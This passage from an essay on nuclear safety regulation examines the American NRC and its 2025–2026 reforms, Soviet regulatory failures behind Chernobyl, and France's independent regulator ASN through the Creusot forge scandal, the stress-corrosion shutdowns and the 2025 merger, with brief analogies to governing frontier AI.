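The split cannot explain most of this improvement. The NRC had the same basic legal duties in 1978, when its performance was poor, as in 2000, and shutdowns also became rarer in countries with other regulators. New reactor designs explain little either, because companies ran almost the same types of reactor throughout. Better fuel, maintenance and training simulators helped. Owners also had a financial incentive to avoid shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing, and this incentive grew after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s.

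The industry's own inspectors deserve part of the credit. The Kemeny Commission said that companies must set and police standards above the legal minimum, and in December 1979 the companies opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams inspect each plant and grade it in private. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. But the institute cannot close a plant, and it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked better when backed by a regulator that could stop a plant's income.

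The NRC has also used this power on a government owner. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shut all five of its working reactors in 1985 because of safety problems, and needed the NRC's approval to restart them. The first came back in 1988, and the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did not produce electricity again until 1991. The TVA had once gone to Congress to escape environmental law, but this time it accepted years of lost output. This case is better evidence for putting a separate regulator over a state owner than any of the NRC's dealings with private companies.

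Although the NRC has had no mandate to promote nuclear power since it began work in 1975, it has also let an owner's finances influence a safety decision. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant by 31 December because of possible cracks, then let it run until mid-February. Workers later found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the company money.

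### The cost of caution

People who favour nuclear power often make the opposite complaint, that the NRC has little reason to hurry because it gets no credit for the electricity a reactor produces. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, writes that many observers will see the AEC's abolition as a turning point for the industry. President Trump's 2025 order on the NRC notes that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since then had started commercial operation.

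Delaying reactors may cause deaths by prolonging the use of coal. A 2023 study led by Lucas Henneman attributed about 460,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal-fired power stations. If more reactors had replaced a tenth of that coal power, and deaths had fallen in proportion, about 46,000 people would have lived longer, roughly as many as the AEC's worst estimate of deaths from a single reactor disaster. Devanney also questions, in *TMI Lessons*, whether regulators should treat an accident like Three Mile Island as intolerable when it caused no detectable radiation harm to the public.

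It is much harder to show that the NRC kept reactors from being built. Orders collapsed from 1974, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Gross cites a federal survey of 28 plants due to open in 1973. Poor labour productivity had delayed them by a total of 84 months, late equipment by 68 months and legal challenges by nine. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that labour supervision and other costs outside the reactor hardware explained over half the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation can add to such costs when it forces changes during construction. The Kemeny Commission warned that rules as voluminous as the NRC's could make plants less safe.

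The complaint is more convincing for new designs. NuScale, which develops small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design application. The NRC's staff took 42 months to review the application, and the agency did not formally certify the design until January 2023.

Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 and became law in July 2024. It cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay and set deadlines for some applications at existing nuclear sites. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would work efficiently and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. This comes close to requiring the NRC to weigh the harm from delay, the remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests. The Act did not create a dual mandate, because it set no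 target for how many reactors the NRC should approve.

Reviews were already getting faster. In May 2025 the NRC approved a larger NuScale design in less than two years.

### White House control

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent regulators, including the NRC, to submit their important rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and the attorney general's reading of the law. A second order, on 23 May, required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, reduce the role of its advisory committee and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. It also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development", which resembles the language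 of the 1954 Act.

On 13 June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said the president had given no cause, although the 1974 Act requires one. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction.

A respectable argument for this kind of control is that voters chose a president who wanted more nuclear power, and unelected commissioners can obstruct such a policy for years. The Kemeny Commission also wanted a regulator whom the president could dismiss, but it wanted this to make responsibility for safety clearer, while Trump's order gave the NRC a growth target. The government also acquired a financial interest in the industry in October 2025, when it agreed to arrange finance for at least $80 billion of reactors from the manufacturer Westinghouse in return for a possible share of the company's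 profits. The president could now direct the regulator and dismiss its members while seeking income from the industry it regulated.

### The rules of 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a new reactor licensing system. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, says the proposal is 553 pages long and may be the most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. Several narrower rules were final or nearly final by mid-November.

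One rule speeds up hearings. The NRC aims to finish most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will begin while the staff is still reviewing an application. This partly addresses a complaint from the 1970s, when critics called the process a "stacked deck" because the staff had made up its mind before they could speak. Those critics also lacked money and experts. Gross puts the average cost of opposing a plant at about $100,000, while a company might spend up to $1 million defending it. A shorter timetable makes it harder for opponents with few resources to contest a plant.

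Another rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, instead of reviewing every application. The committee's chairman supports the change. Familiar designs probably do need less expert attention, but they can still have safety problems, as the damaged lid at Davis-Besse showed.

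The most disputed proposal is to drop the American requirement that nuclear operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the legal caps. The caps are 5,000 millirem a year for a nuclear worker and 100 for a member of the public. The requirement is about fifty years old and is based on a model in which every dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains, however, that scientists can hardly distinguish the effects of very small doses from those of other causes. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) links the plan to a push by Trump.

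The proposal would keep the dose caps and require operators to take stronger precautions as doses approached them. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "we're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The NRC expects industry practice to keep doses low.

Power-plant workers with a measurable dose receive about 100 millirem a year on average. By the usual estimate, 100 millirem adds about a one in 20,000 chance of eventually dying of cancer, which is close to an average American worker's yearly chance of dying in an accident at work. Companies can spend a great deal to reduce this small risk, but a worker at the cap would face fifty times that risk each year. The large fall in doses since 1980 happened mostly below the cap, so the caps alone cannot explain it.

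### Test reactors that the NRC does not license

The Energy Department has moved further back towards the AEC's position. Under another order of May 2025, it authorises private companies' test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. Trump told the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to have three of them reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026 (Patteson, 2026, *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline*). The department was therefore judging the safety of reactors that its own head had been told to deliver by that date. In January NPR reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety directives and shown the new versions to the companies but not to the public.

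The Department of Energy met the deadline, though Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, write that the hard part comes next. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the third reactor, Deployable Energy's Unity, had started in time. *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) reports that a fourth, built by Aalo Atomics, reached criticality at Idaho National Laboratory by 4 July. The department describes Aalo's as a zero-power test, which checks the physics of the core while producing almost no heat, so it shows little about whether the reactor could survive a loss of cooling.

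The 1974 Act requires an NRC licence for a reactor that demonstrates a design's suitability for commercial use. The administration treats these small reactors as research reactors, although their builders plainly hope to sell the designs. Supporters can fairly say that small experiments are a good way to learn, and that a full commercial licence would be excessive for a reactor that makes hardly any heat. A law that exempted a state AI laboratory's experiments from licensing would likewise have to distinguish testing a system from preparing it for use.

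The NRC finalised a rule in October that lets companies use results from Energy Department and military reactors in their commercial applications. E&E News had reported in July 2025 that a member of the White House's cost-cutting team told NRC leaders to "rubber stamp" designs those departments had tested. The rule does not go that far, because applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). But the text of the rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, cites the February 2025 order on White House review. NRC staff who reject the Energy Department's evidence would be overruling a department that answers to the president, while working under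 rules the White House had reviewed.

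## Soviet nuclear power and the Chernobyl accident

American nuclear officials have always had to deal with outsiders, including private reactor owners, courts, newspapers and political opponents. In the Soviet Union the state designed, built, ran and inspected every nuclear power plant, and the Communist Party controlled the courts and the press. On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. About thirty people died in the following months. Estimates of later deaths vary widely. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) cites a United Nations study projecting about 4,000 deaths among clean-up workers and evacuees, and a Greenpeace figure of 200,000 by 2004.

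### Two ministries and a weak inspectorate

The Soviet state divided nuclear power between two ministries. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name hid that it made nuclear weapons, was responsible for reactor designs and fuel. The Ministry of Power built and ran most of the plants.

| Body | Role at Chernobyl |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Medium Machine Building | Supervised the reactor's design and supplied its fuel |
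| NIKIET, a design institute under that ministry | Chief designer of the reactor |
| Kurchatov Institute, a physics laboratory | Scientific manager of the design |
| Ministry of Power | Built and ran the plant |
| Gosatomenergonadzor, a state committee | Inspected nuclear safety from 1983 |

Chernobyl used RBMK reactors. Planners had compared three reactor types for the site and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and cost, but Soviet industry could supply its parts. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, told Nuclear Engineering International that the country could not make enough of the large steel vessels that the main alternative needed. He also said the government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas.

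Safety inspection began inside the weapons ministry, which set up a special nuclear safety inspectorate in 1972, according to Rostekhnadzor's *History*, the Russian regulator's own account. Soviet rules required designers to list every way a reactor broke the safety regulations and get permission for each. The designers of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed none, and in 1975 the ministry's own safety body approved their report. A Soviet commission chaired by Steinberg later found that the design broke nine articles of the regulations.

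In July 1983 the government turned the ministry's inspectorate into a state committee, Gosatomenergonadzor. The committee was formally separate from the ministry, but no nuclear law backed it, it could not issue fines, and it had few experts of its own. It checked only the nuclear parts of a plant and left the turbines and pressurised pipes to other inspectors. The regulations did not require Chernobyl's managers to ask for its approval before the 1986 test.

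Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016) says that two Soviet inspectors, Yevgeny Simonov and Yuri Laushkin, warned in a 1983 report that the reactor type was dangerous and would sooner or later have a serious accident. Nobody acted on the report. After the explosion, a court sent Laushkin to prison for failing to enforce the rules.

### Why the reactor could run away

The RBMK used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry off heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, but it absorbed fewer when it turned to steam, so the power could rise, boil more water and rise again. In an American power reactor, water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction dies down if the water boils away.

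Engineers compare such effects with β, the small fraction of neutrons that the fuel releases late, seconds or more after atoms split. These late neutrons make the chain reaction slow enough to control. If a disturbance adds more than β to the reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow), the reaction can grow without them, and power may multiply many times within a second. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that losing all the water from an RBMK would lower its reactivity by about 2β with fresh fuel but raise it by 4β or 5β with older fuel. The designers had calculated that such a loss would shut the reactor down.

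The second fault was in the control rods. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator raised the rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down again, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core could rise before the absorbing section arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

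The danger depended on how much absorber was already in the core, which operators counted in equivalent rods. Calculations after the accident gave these results:

| Equivalent rods in the core | Effect of the emergency shutdown on reactivity |
|---|---|
| 30 | Strong fall |
| 15, the minimum the rules allowed | Fall of less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Rise for the first eight seconds |

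During the test the operators had six to eight.

### Warnings before 1986

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed in the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, and the plant released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But in 1976 the Kurchatov Institute argued that the RBMK needed an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of steam. A commission of the weapons ministry asked only for more calculations and experiments to check whether the existing system was adequate. The RBMKs got a faster system, which worked in 2.5 seconds, only after the Chernobyl accident.

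The ministry did not tell the staff of other plants what had really happened at Leningrad. Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in July 1986 that he had not known of the Leningrad accident. The minutes appear in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986).

Physicists measured the control-rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the reactor at Chernobyl that later exploded. In December the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown might add reactivity, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangers. NIKIET, which designed the reactors, wrote to plant directors, including Bryukhanov at Chernobyl, on 2 February 1984. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website that has published a translation of the letter, attributes the discovery to Ignalina's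 operators.

The letter described the effect without alarm as "a known phenomenon", put it at 0.03β for a group of 24 emergency rods, and said that nobody had seen it when all the rods fell together. It proposed that operators should never fully raise more than 150 rods (Chernobyl's newer reactors had 211). Nobody added this limit to the operating rules. Steinberg's commission thought the limit would have been too weak, because it would still have allowed as few as three to five equivalent rods in the core.

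The KGB warned about Chernobyl three years before the accident. Its memorandum *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983) ranked it among the three most dangerous nuclear plants in the country.

Operators did not understand the risk, partly because of secrecy. Wellerstein, reviewing Sonja Schmid's history of the Soviet nuclear industry, notes that operators had enormous responsibility but their superiors did not trust them with every detail, some of which were military secrets. The designers also failed to work out how serious the faults were. Soviet institutes had no adequate three-dimensional computer models of the core until shortly before the accident, and years of running military reactors had convinced the designers that correct instructions were enough to keep a reactor safe. The operators knew they needed 15 rods in the core, but thought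 the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he had not known the reason for the rule.

### How the official account changed

The 1986 test was meant to show whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down after an electricity failure. The plant should have passed this test before the reactor entered service in 1983. The operators planned to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but its power fell almost to zero. They could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, and they went ahead with the test anyway. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and steam blew the reactor apart.

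Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo on 3 July that the operators' mistakes were the main cause. But he also described the faults in the rods and the effect of steam, and called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous". Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, defended the reactor and asked who had needed such a senseless experiment. The Politburo dismissed two deputy ministers, a deputy director of NIKIET, and the head of the inspectorate, Yevgeny Kulov, according to Papers Past's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*.

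Soviet scientists presented a much more one-sided account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna that August. Their 382-page report focused on the operators' negligence and did not mention the control-rod fault, though it also promised technical changes to the reactors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The IAEA's safety advisory group found the Soviet explanation plausible and repeated most of it in its first report, INSAG-1. In 1987 a Soviet court gave Bryukhanov and two of his engineers ten-year sentences.

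Foreign analysts had trouble reproducing the explosion from the Soviet figures, and some suggested that the control rods had added power. Soviet experts admitted in 1987 that they had. In 1990 the Soviet regulator asked Steinberg to lead a new investigation. NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give him their data, so his team used evidence from the criminal trial, with permission from the deputy chairman of the Supreme Court. Steinberg, a former Chernobyl engineer, had reason to sympathise with the operators, but specialists at the weapons ministry's own institutes did much of the analysis. He also says that a separate report signed by the heads of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute largely agreed with his.

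The advisory group revised its account in November 1992, in the report known as INSAG-7, and withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, no rule had forbidden them to run the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorised them to switch off the emergency cooling system, and doing so made no difference to the explosion. The group still blamed the operators for running with too few control rods in the core and changing the test on the spot, but it put more weight than before on the reactor's design and on an "insufficiently effective regulatory regime that was unable to counter pressures for production".

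### Ownership, secrecy or regulation?

State ownership did create pressure to produce. Bryukhanov's salary doubled when the plant met its electricity quota, and his staff's pay also depended on output. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that such rewards will draw effort away from safety. But private owners reward output too, and warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them at privately owned plants. The operators of Three Mile Island never received a clear warning about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, even though private companies owned both plants and a separate regulator supervised them.

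Finland's state power company, Imatran Voima, also bought Soviet reactors, for its plant at Loviisa. They were of a safer type than the RBMK, and Finland fitted them with Western containment and control systems, as World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland* describes. The plant has never had a serious accident. This doesn't show that Finland would have run an RBMK safely, but it does show that a state owner could buy Soviet reactors and still insist on protections that the Soviet Union had left out.

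Dictatorship helps explain why known faults lasted so long. In the American cooling dispute, critics used public hearings and the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the AEC's internal memoranda, but Soviet citizens had neither of these tools. Even Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, could not argue freely about where to build reactors. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, saying that officials had "gagged" Dollezhal after an article on the subject in 1979.

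Soviet physicists had found the RBMK's faults before the explosion, without the independent safety reviews that INSAG-7 argues would surely have exposed them. But the country had no body outside the weapons ministry that could keep the reactors shut until the designers fixed the faults. The regulator, Gosatomenergonadzor, had been legally separate for almost three years before the explosion, but it lacked that power.

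Events after the accident suggest that secrecy and weak regulation did more than state ownership to keep the reactors' faults in place. In 1991 the state still owned every reactor, but the regulator could contradict the government's account of Chernobyl now that Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and it had recruited experienced engineers from the plants. This evidence is imperfect, because the disaster had also discredited the weapons ministry. State ownership did make secrecy and weak regulation easier, since nobody outside the state had a reactor or data of their own to challenge the designers with. A democratic government that built frontier AI inside a secret military programme could recreate part of this problem through classification, without censoring the press.

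### The international rule on separation

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in October 1996 (STUK, *Finnish 9th national report as referred to in Article 5*, 2022). It had 95 parties by April 2024 (IAEA, 2024). Article 8 requires "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy" (reprinted by the Red Cross federation IFRC, 2020). It also requires each country to give its regulator enough authority, expertise and money.

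A government can own a power company and still comply with the article by putting the company and its regulator under different officials and giving the regulator legal power over the company. France has a state-owned operator and a separate safety authority. In Finland, the prime minister's office has managed the state's majority stake in Fortum, which now runs Loviisa, while the regulator, STUK, has been under the health ministry.

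Russia set up a nuclear regulator outside its atomic energy ministry after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that officials compared the regulator to the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But in 1995 President Boris Yeltsin removed military nuclear sites from its authority.

Countries report on their compliance and question one another at review meetings, but the Convention sets no penalties. Japan had belonged to it for about fifteen years at the time of the Fukushima accident, and its regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. India joined in 2005, and in 2012 its national auditor found that the nuclear regulator was still a subordinate office. It answered to a commission whose chairman also headed the department that owned the country's power reactors. The Convention covers only civil power plants on land, so it does not require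 a separate regulator for naval reactors or weapons plants.

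## French state-owned reactors under a separate regulator

France separates nuclear regulation from promotion, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires, and has tested this separation at great expense. The state controls Électricité de France (EDF), which runs all the country's power reactors, while a regulator outside the company and the ministries decides whether each reactor may run. The state created EDF in 1946 by nationalising private power companies, sold about 15 percent of it from 2005, and bought those shares back in 2023. If state ownership alone made regulators lenient, the French regulator should be lenient, because reactors supply most of the country's electricity and every long shutdown costs the government money.

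The accident record is too short to show whether the French system worked. Lorino (2024) cites 20 years without a serious incident as proof that it did. By the method the AEC's consultants used in 1965, a clean record of that length, roughly 1,150 reactor-years, gives 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a meltdown is below about one in 380 per reactor-year. How EDF and the regulator responded when they found faults is better evidence.

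### From the atomic energy agency to an independent authority

In the 1960s the state's atomic energy agency, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), designed France's reactors and employed most of the people who could judge their safety. Fuel melted in an EDF reactor at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux in 1969. Four years later the government set up a small safety inspectorate, but put it inside the industry ministry just before France began ordering dozens of reactors. The inspectors' technical advisers still worked for the CEA. In a history of this period, Mangeon and Pallez (2018) describe a flexible style of regulation in which a small circle of experts from the state and EDF worked out the rules together.

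The regulator gained its independence slowly. The environment ministry became its second supervisor in 1991. In 1998 a member of parliament, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, wrote a report for the prime minister on what he called the long march towards independence and transparency. In 2002 the government moved the technical advisers from the CEA to a new public institute, the IRSN. Parliament made the inspectorate an independent authority, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), in June 2006. In *L'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, autorité administrative indépendante*, Lacoste (2007) gives ASN's resources as 420 staff and €50 million a year, plus technical advice from the IRSN worth €70 million. Lacoste, ASN's first chairman, had run the old inspectorate, so ASN, like the NRC, began with its predecessor's people.

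Five commissioners run the authority. Under the *Loi no 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (Journal officiel, 2006), the president of the republic chooses three, including the chairman, and the heads of the two houses of parliament choose one each. Commissioners serve full time for six years and normally cannot serve a second term, so they have no reappointment to seek. They may not take instructions from the government or anyone else. The president can dismiss a commissioner for a serious breach of duty.

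ASN decides whether a new reactor may start, sets its technical conditions, and can suspend it if a serious risk is imminent. Ministers kept the power to authorise new plants and to approve ASN's general technical rules. They can also suspend a plant, but the law gave them no power to make ASN approve a start-up.

ASN must publish its opinions and decisions and report to parliament every year. Anyone may ask EDF for safety information about a plant and go to court if it refuses. Every site has a local commission of councillors, environmental groups, trade unionists and others, which can pay for its own expert studies. People living near American reactors in the 1960s had no comparable rights.

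The Green politicians Cochet, Billard and Mamère (2006) opposed the new authority in *Amendement n° 186*. They argued that the state could not hand over its sovereign duties to such an authority, and that the bill made commissioners independent of the government but not of the operators. The second claim was overstated, because the law forbids commissioners to hold any interest that could affect their impartiality. However, it does allow a former EDF manager to become a commissioner after declaring the connection.

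### Suspect steel and false records, 2015–2017

On 7 April 2015 ASN announced that parts of the reactor vessel at Flamanville, a plant EDF was building in Normandy, contained too much carbon. Extra carbon makes steel less able to stop a crack from spreading. Areva, which was also mostly state-owned, had made the parts at its Creusot forge in Burgundy. ASN told both companies to look for the same fault elsewhere.

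The problem affected the steam generators of 18 working reactors. It was worst in 12 of them, whose parts came from a private Japanese company. Seven of the 12 were already shut or about to shut for refuelling. On 18 October 2016, according to ASN's *Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors*, the regulator ordered inspections at the other five within three months, which meant stopping them early. An EDF executive, Dominique Minière, told a parliamentary hearing that EDF had proposed these checks itself. But the order made them compulsory, and none of the 12 could restart without ASN's approval. In January 2017, EDF had to ask ASN for two more weeks for one reactor because cold weather was straining the grid.

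Areva also searched the forge's records. Its first review went back only to 2010, and ASN (2016) rejected it as superficial. The next review found irregularities in the records of about 400 parts made since 1965. The transcript of the parliamentary hearing, OPECST's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, sur le contrôle des équipements sous pression* (2016), gives an example. The steel in a new steam generator had to absorb at least 60 joules in an impact test. The forge's own record showed results of 42, 42 and 165 joules, but the file it gave ASN showed 98, 120 and 165.

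At Fessenheim 2, near the German border, the forge had failed to cut off enough of a steel ingot, leaving impurities in a steam generator. EDF shut the reactor on 13 June 2016. A month later ASN suspended the steam generator's certificate, so EDF could not restart the reactor, and it stayed shut until 2018. Minière estimated that all these checks cost EDF several hundred million euros in 2016.

ASN was tough in 2016, but it had been slow. It had inspected the Creusot site 49 times since 2005, according to its *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017). Nuclear Engineering International describes a letter from December 2005 in which ASN warned EDF about the forge's work. Lacoste visited the following month and later said it had left him devastated. The forge went on to make the Flamanville parts, and a witness told a National Assembly inquiry that ASN had imposed no penalty. Pierre-Franck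 Chevet, ASN's chairman in 2016, admitted that checks by Areva, EDF and ASN had all missed what looked like falsification.

The Flamanville vessel was already in place when ASN announced the carbon fault. ASN accepted the vessel in 2018 after further tests, on condition that EDF later replace the lid. Money already spent on a reactor puts pressure on a regulator to approve it, as the trade unions that sued over the Fermi reactor had predicted. But state ownership does not explain the bad steel or the false records. Areva bought the forge only in 2006, four decades after the earliest suspect records.

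### Stress corrosion and the energy crisis, 2021–2022

In October 2021 EDF told ASN that a routine ten-yearly inspection at Civaux 1, in western France, had found signs of damage in pipes that carry emergency cooling water to the core. EDF cut out sections and found cracks five or six millimetres deep in walls three centimetres thick. The cause was stress corrosion, in which the metal, the water and mechanical strain together open a crack, and nobody had expected it in these pipes.

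EDF shut Civaux 2 on 19 November for the same checks. It then stopped the two other reactors of that design, at Chooz, on 16 and 18 December, with winter beginning and electricity prices already very high. Inspectors also found cracks at Penly 1, a reactor of a different type. EDF reviewed ten years of inspection results for the whole fleet and stopped seven more reactors in early 2022, bringing the total to twelve. Only 30 of its 56 reactors were running on 20 April, Le Monde reported, partly because the pandemic had delayed ordinary maintenance.

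| When | Reactors | Who stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Fessenheim 2 | EDF; ASN then kept it shut |
| 2016 | 7 with Japanese parts | EDF, for scheduled refuelling |
| From October 2016 | 5 with Japanese parts | ASN, by an order that EDF accepted |
| 2021 | Civaux 1, Penly 1 | EDF, for ten-yearly inspections |
| November–December 2021 | Civaux 2, Chooz B1 and B2 | EDF |
| Early 2022 | 7 others | EDF |

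EDF therefore made the decision in most cases, including all the corrosion shutdowns, but the rules limited its choice. Cédric Lewandowski, who ran EDF's reactors, told the hearing recorded in OPECST's *Audition publique sur les problèmes de corrosion sous contrainte* (2022) that French rules allow a pipe with such cracks to stay in service only after a long technical review. Repairing the pipes was the quickest way to restart the reactors. A company will often shut down without being ordered to if it expects its regulator to refuse permission to keep operating.

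The shutdowns coincided with soaring gas and electricity prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That year, France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years, and EDF had to buy replacement power at high prices. EDF estimated that the fall in nuclear output reduced its 2022 earnings by about €29 billion, and it made a net loss of €17.9 billion. The government added to that loss by making EDF sell extra electricity to its competitors at a low price.

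Alexandre Sabatou, a member of parliament, asked at the hearing whether stopping so many reactors for such shallow cracks had been excessive. ASN's chairman, Bernard Doroszczuk, had already said there was little margin between the cracks found and the size at which a pipe could break when the emergency system switched on. The IRSN calculated that the fuel in the most common large type of reactor would survive even if two of these pipes broke at once. That made a catastrophe unlikely, but nobody knew how deep the other cracks were. In early 2023 EDF found one at Penly 1 that went 23 millimetres into a 27-millimetre wall, beside a weld that workers had repaired during construction.

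Yves Marignac, an independent nuclear analyst, questioned EDF's caution at the hearing. EDF had stopped all four reactors of the Civaux design as a precaution, but when Penly 1 turned out to have cracks, it did not stop the other eleven reactors of Penly's design. Marignac thought EDF treated the two designs differently because of the effect on the electricity supply. He also criticised EDF for wanting to leave one or two suspected cracks at Cattenom 1 until after the winter. Lewandowski denied that EDF ever traded safety against supply. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022) reported that the damage at Penly looked less severe at first, which could also explain why EDF did not stop the other eleven. Both considerations may have influenced EDF.

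### Shared careers and political pressure

The people who regulate French reactors often have the same training as the people who promote them. Lacoste, Chevet and Pierre-Marie Abadie, who became chairman in late 2024, all belonged to the Corps des Mines, an elite body of state engineers. So did Anne Lauvergeon, who ran Areva from 2001 to 2011. Chevet headed the government's energy and climate policy directorate immediately before joining ASN. Abadie had been director of energy there, and then ran the state's radioactive waste agency, which the regulator supervises.

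This closeness could help explain why ASN did not punish anyone over the forge in 2006, but it did not stop Chevet from ordering the five inspections in 2016, after what he described as a stream of form letters accusing ASN of incompetence. The single-term limit probably helps commissioners stay independent, although a chairman may still want another senior job from the state afterwards.

Ministers have also tried to anticipate the regulator's decisions in public. In February 2016 the energy minister, Ségolène Royal, said she was ready to let reactors run for ten years beyond the age of forty. ASN was still studying the question and did not agree until 2021, with conditions. In September 2022 Agnès Pannier-Runacher, then energy minister, announced that EDF had promised to restart every reactor by the winter, though each restart depended on safety checks. Marignac said the government wanted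 signals that would calm the electricity markets. EDF's forecasts for that winter were about 10 gigawatts higher than even the grid operator's optimistic forecast.

In the summer of 2022, ASN responded to the energy crisis by temporarily letting five plants discharge warmer water into rivers than their permits allowed. This put fish at risk, not the reactors, and ASN published its decisions. But it shows that a national energy shortage can influence an independent regulator's decisions.

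### The merger of 2025

The government proposed in February 2023 to merge ASN with the IRSN, the institute that gave it technical advice. The Sénat, the upper house, wrote in its summary of the later bill that the proposal surprised everyone. The lower house rejected it that spring. The government tried again in December and got the bill's main article restored after a committee struck it out. The law passed in May 2024, and on 1 January 2025 about 500 ASN officials and most of the IRSN's 1,600 employees moved into a single authority, the ASNR.

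The government wanted a single body mainly because of workload. President Macron wanted to build at least six new reactors and keep the old ones running longer, and start-ups were proposing small reactors of new types. At a committee meeting of the Assemblée nationale, supporters argued that these plans would bring more safety files, and more complicated ones. They said a single body could share scarce specialists and settle technical questions without passing papers between two institutions. ASN had complained for years about a shortage of staff.

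Trade unions objected that the merger put the investigator and the judge in the same office. Guimbretiere (2024), in *Pour une sûreté nucléaire robuste, fiable et transparente*, compared the IRSN to forensic police. Energygeopole's *Nuclear safety in France* (2023) reports that Le Déaut had warned in 1998 against tying the regulator too closely to its experts. Members of parliament complained that they could not see the report behind the president's decision. The report's author, Daniel Verwaerde, had run the CEA, the agency that once housed the safety experts.

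The merger does not create a dual mandate, because the ASNR has no duty to promote nuclear power. The NRC also has its own research office. But France may have lost a second opinion that outsiders could read. The IRSN used to publish its advice under its own name, and at the 2022 hearing its director said openly that it had not yet convinced EDF that oxygen in the water mattered. Managers inside a single authority can settle such a disagreement before the public hears of it.

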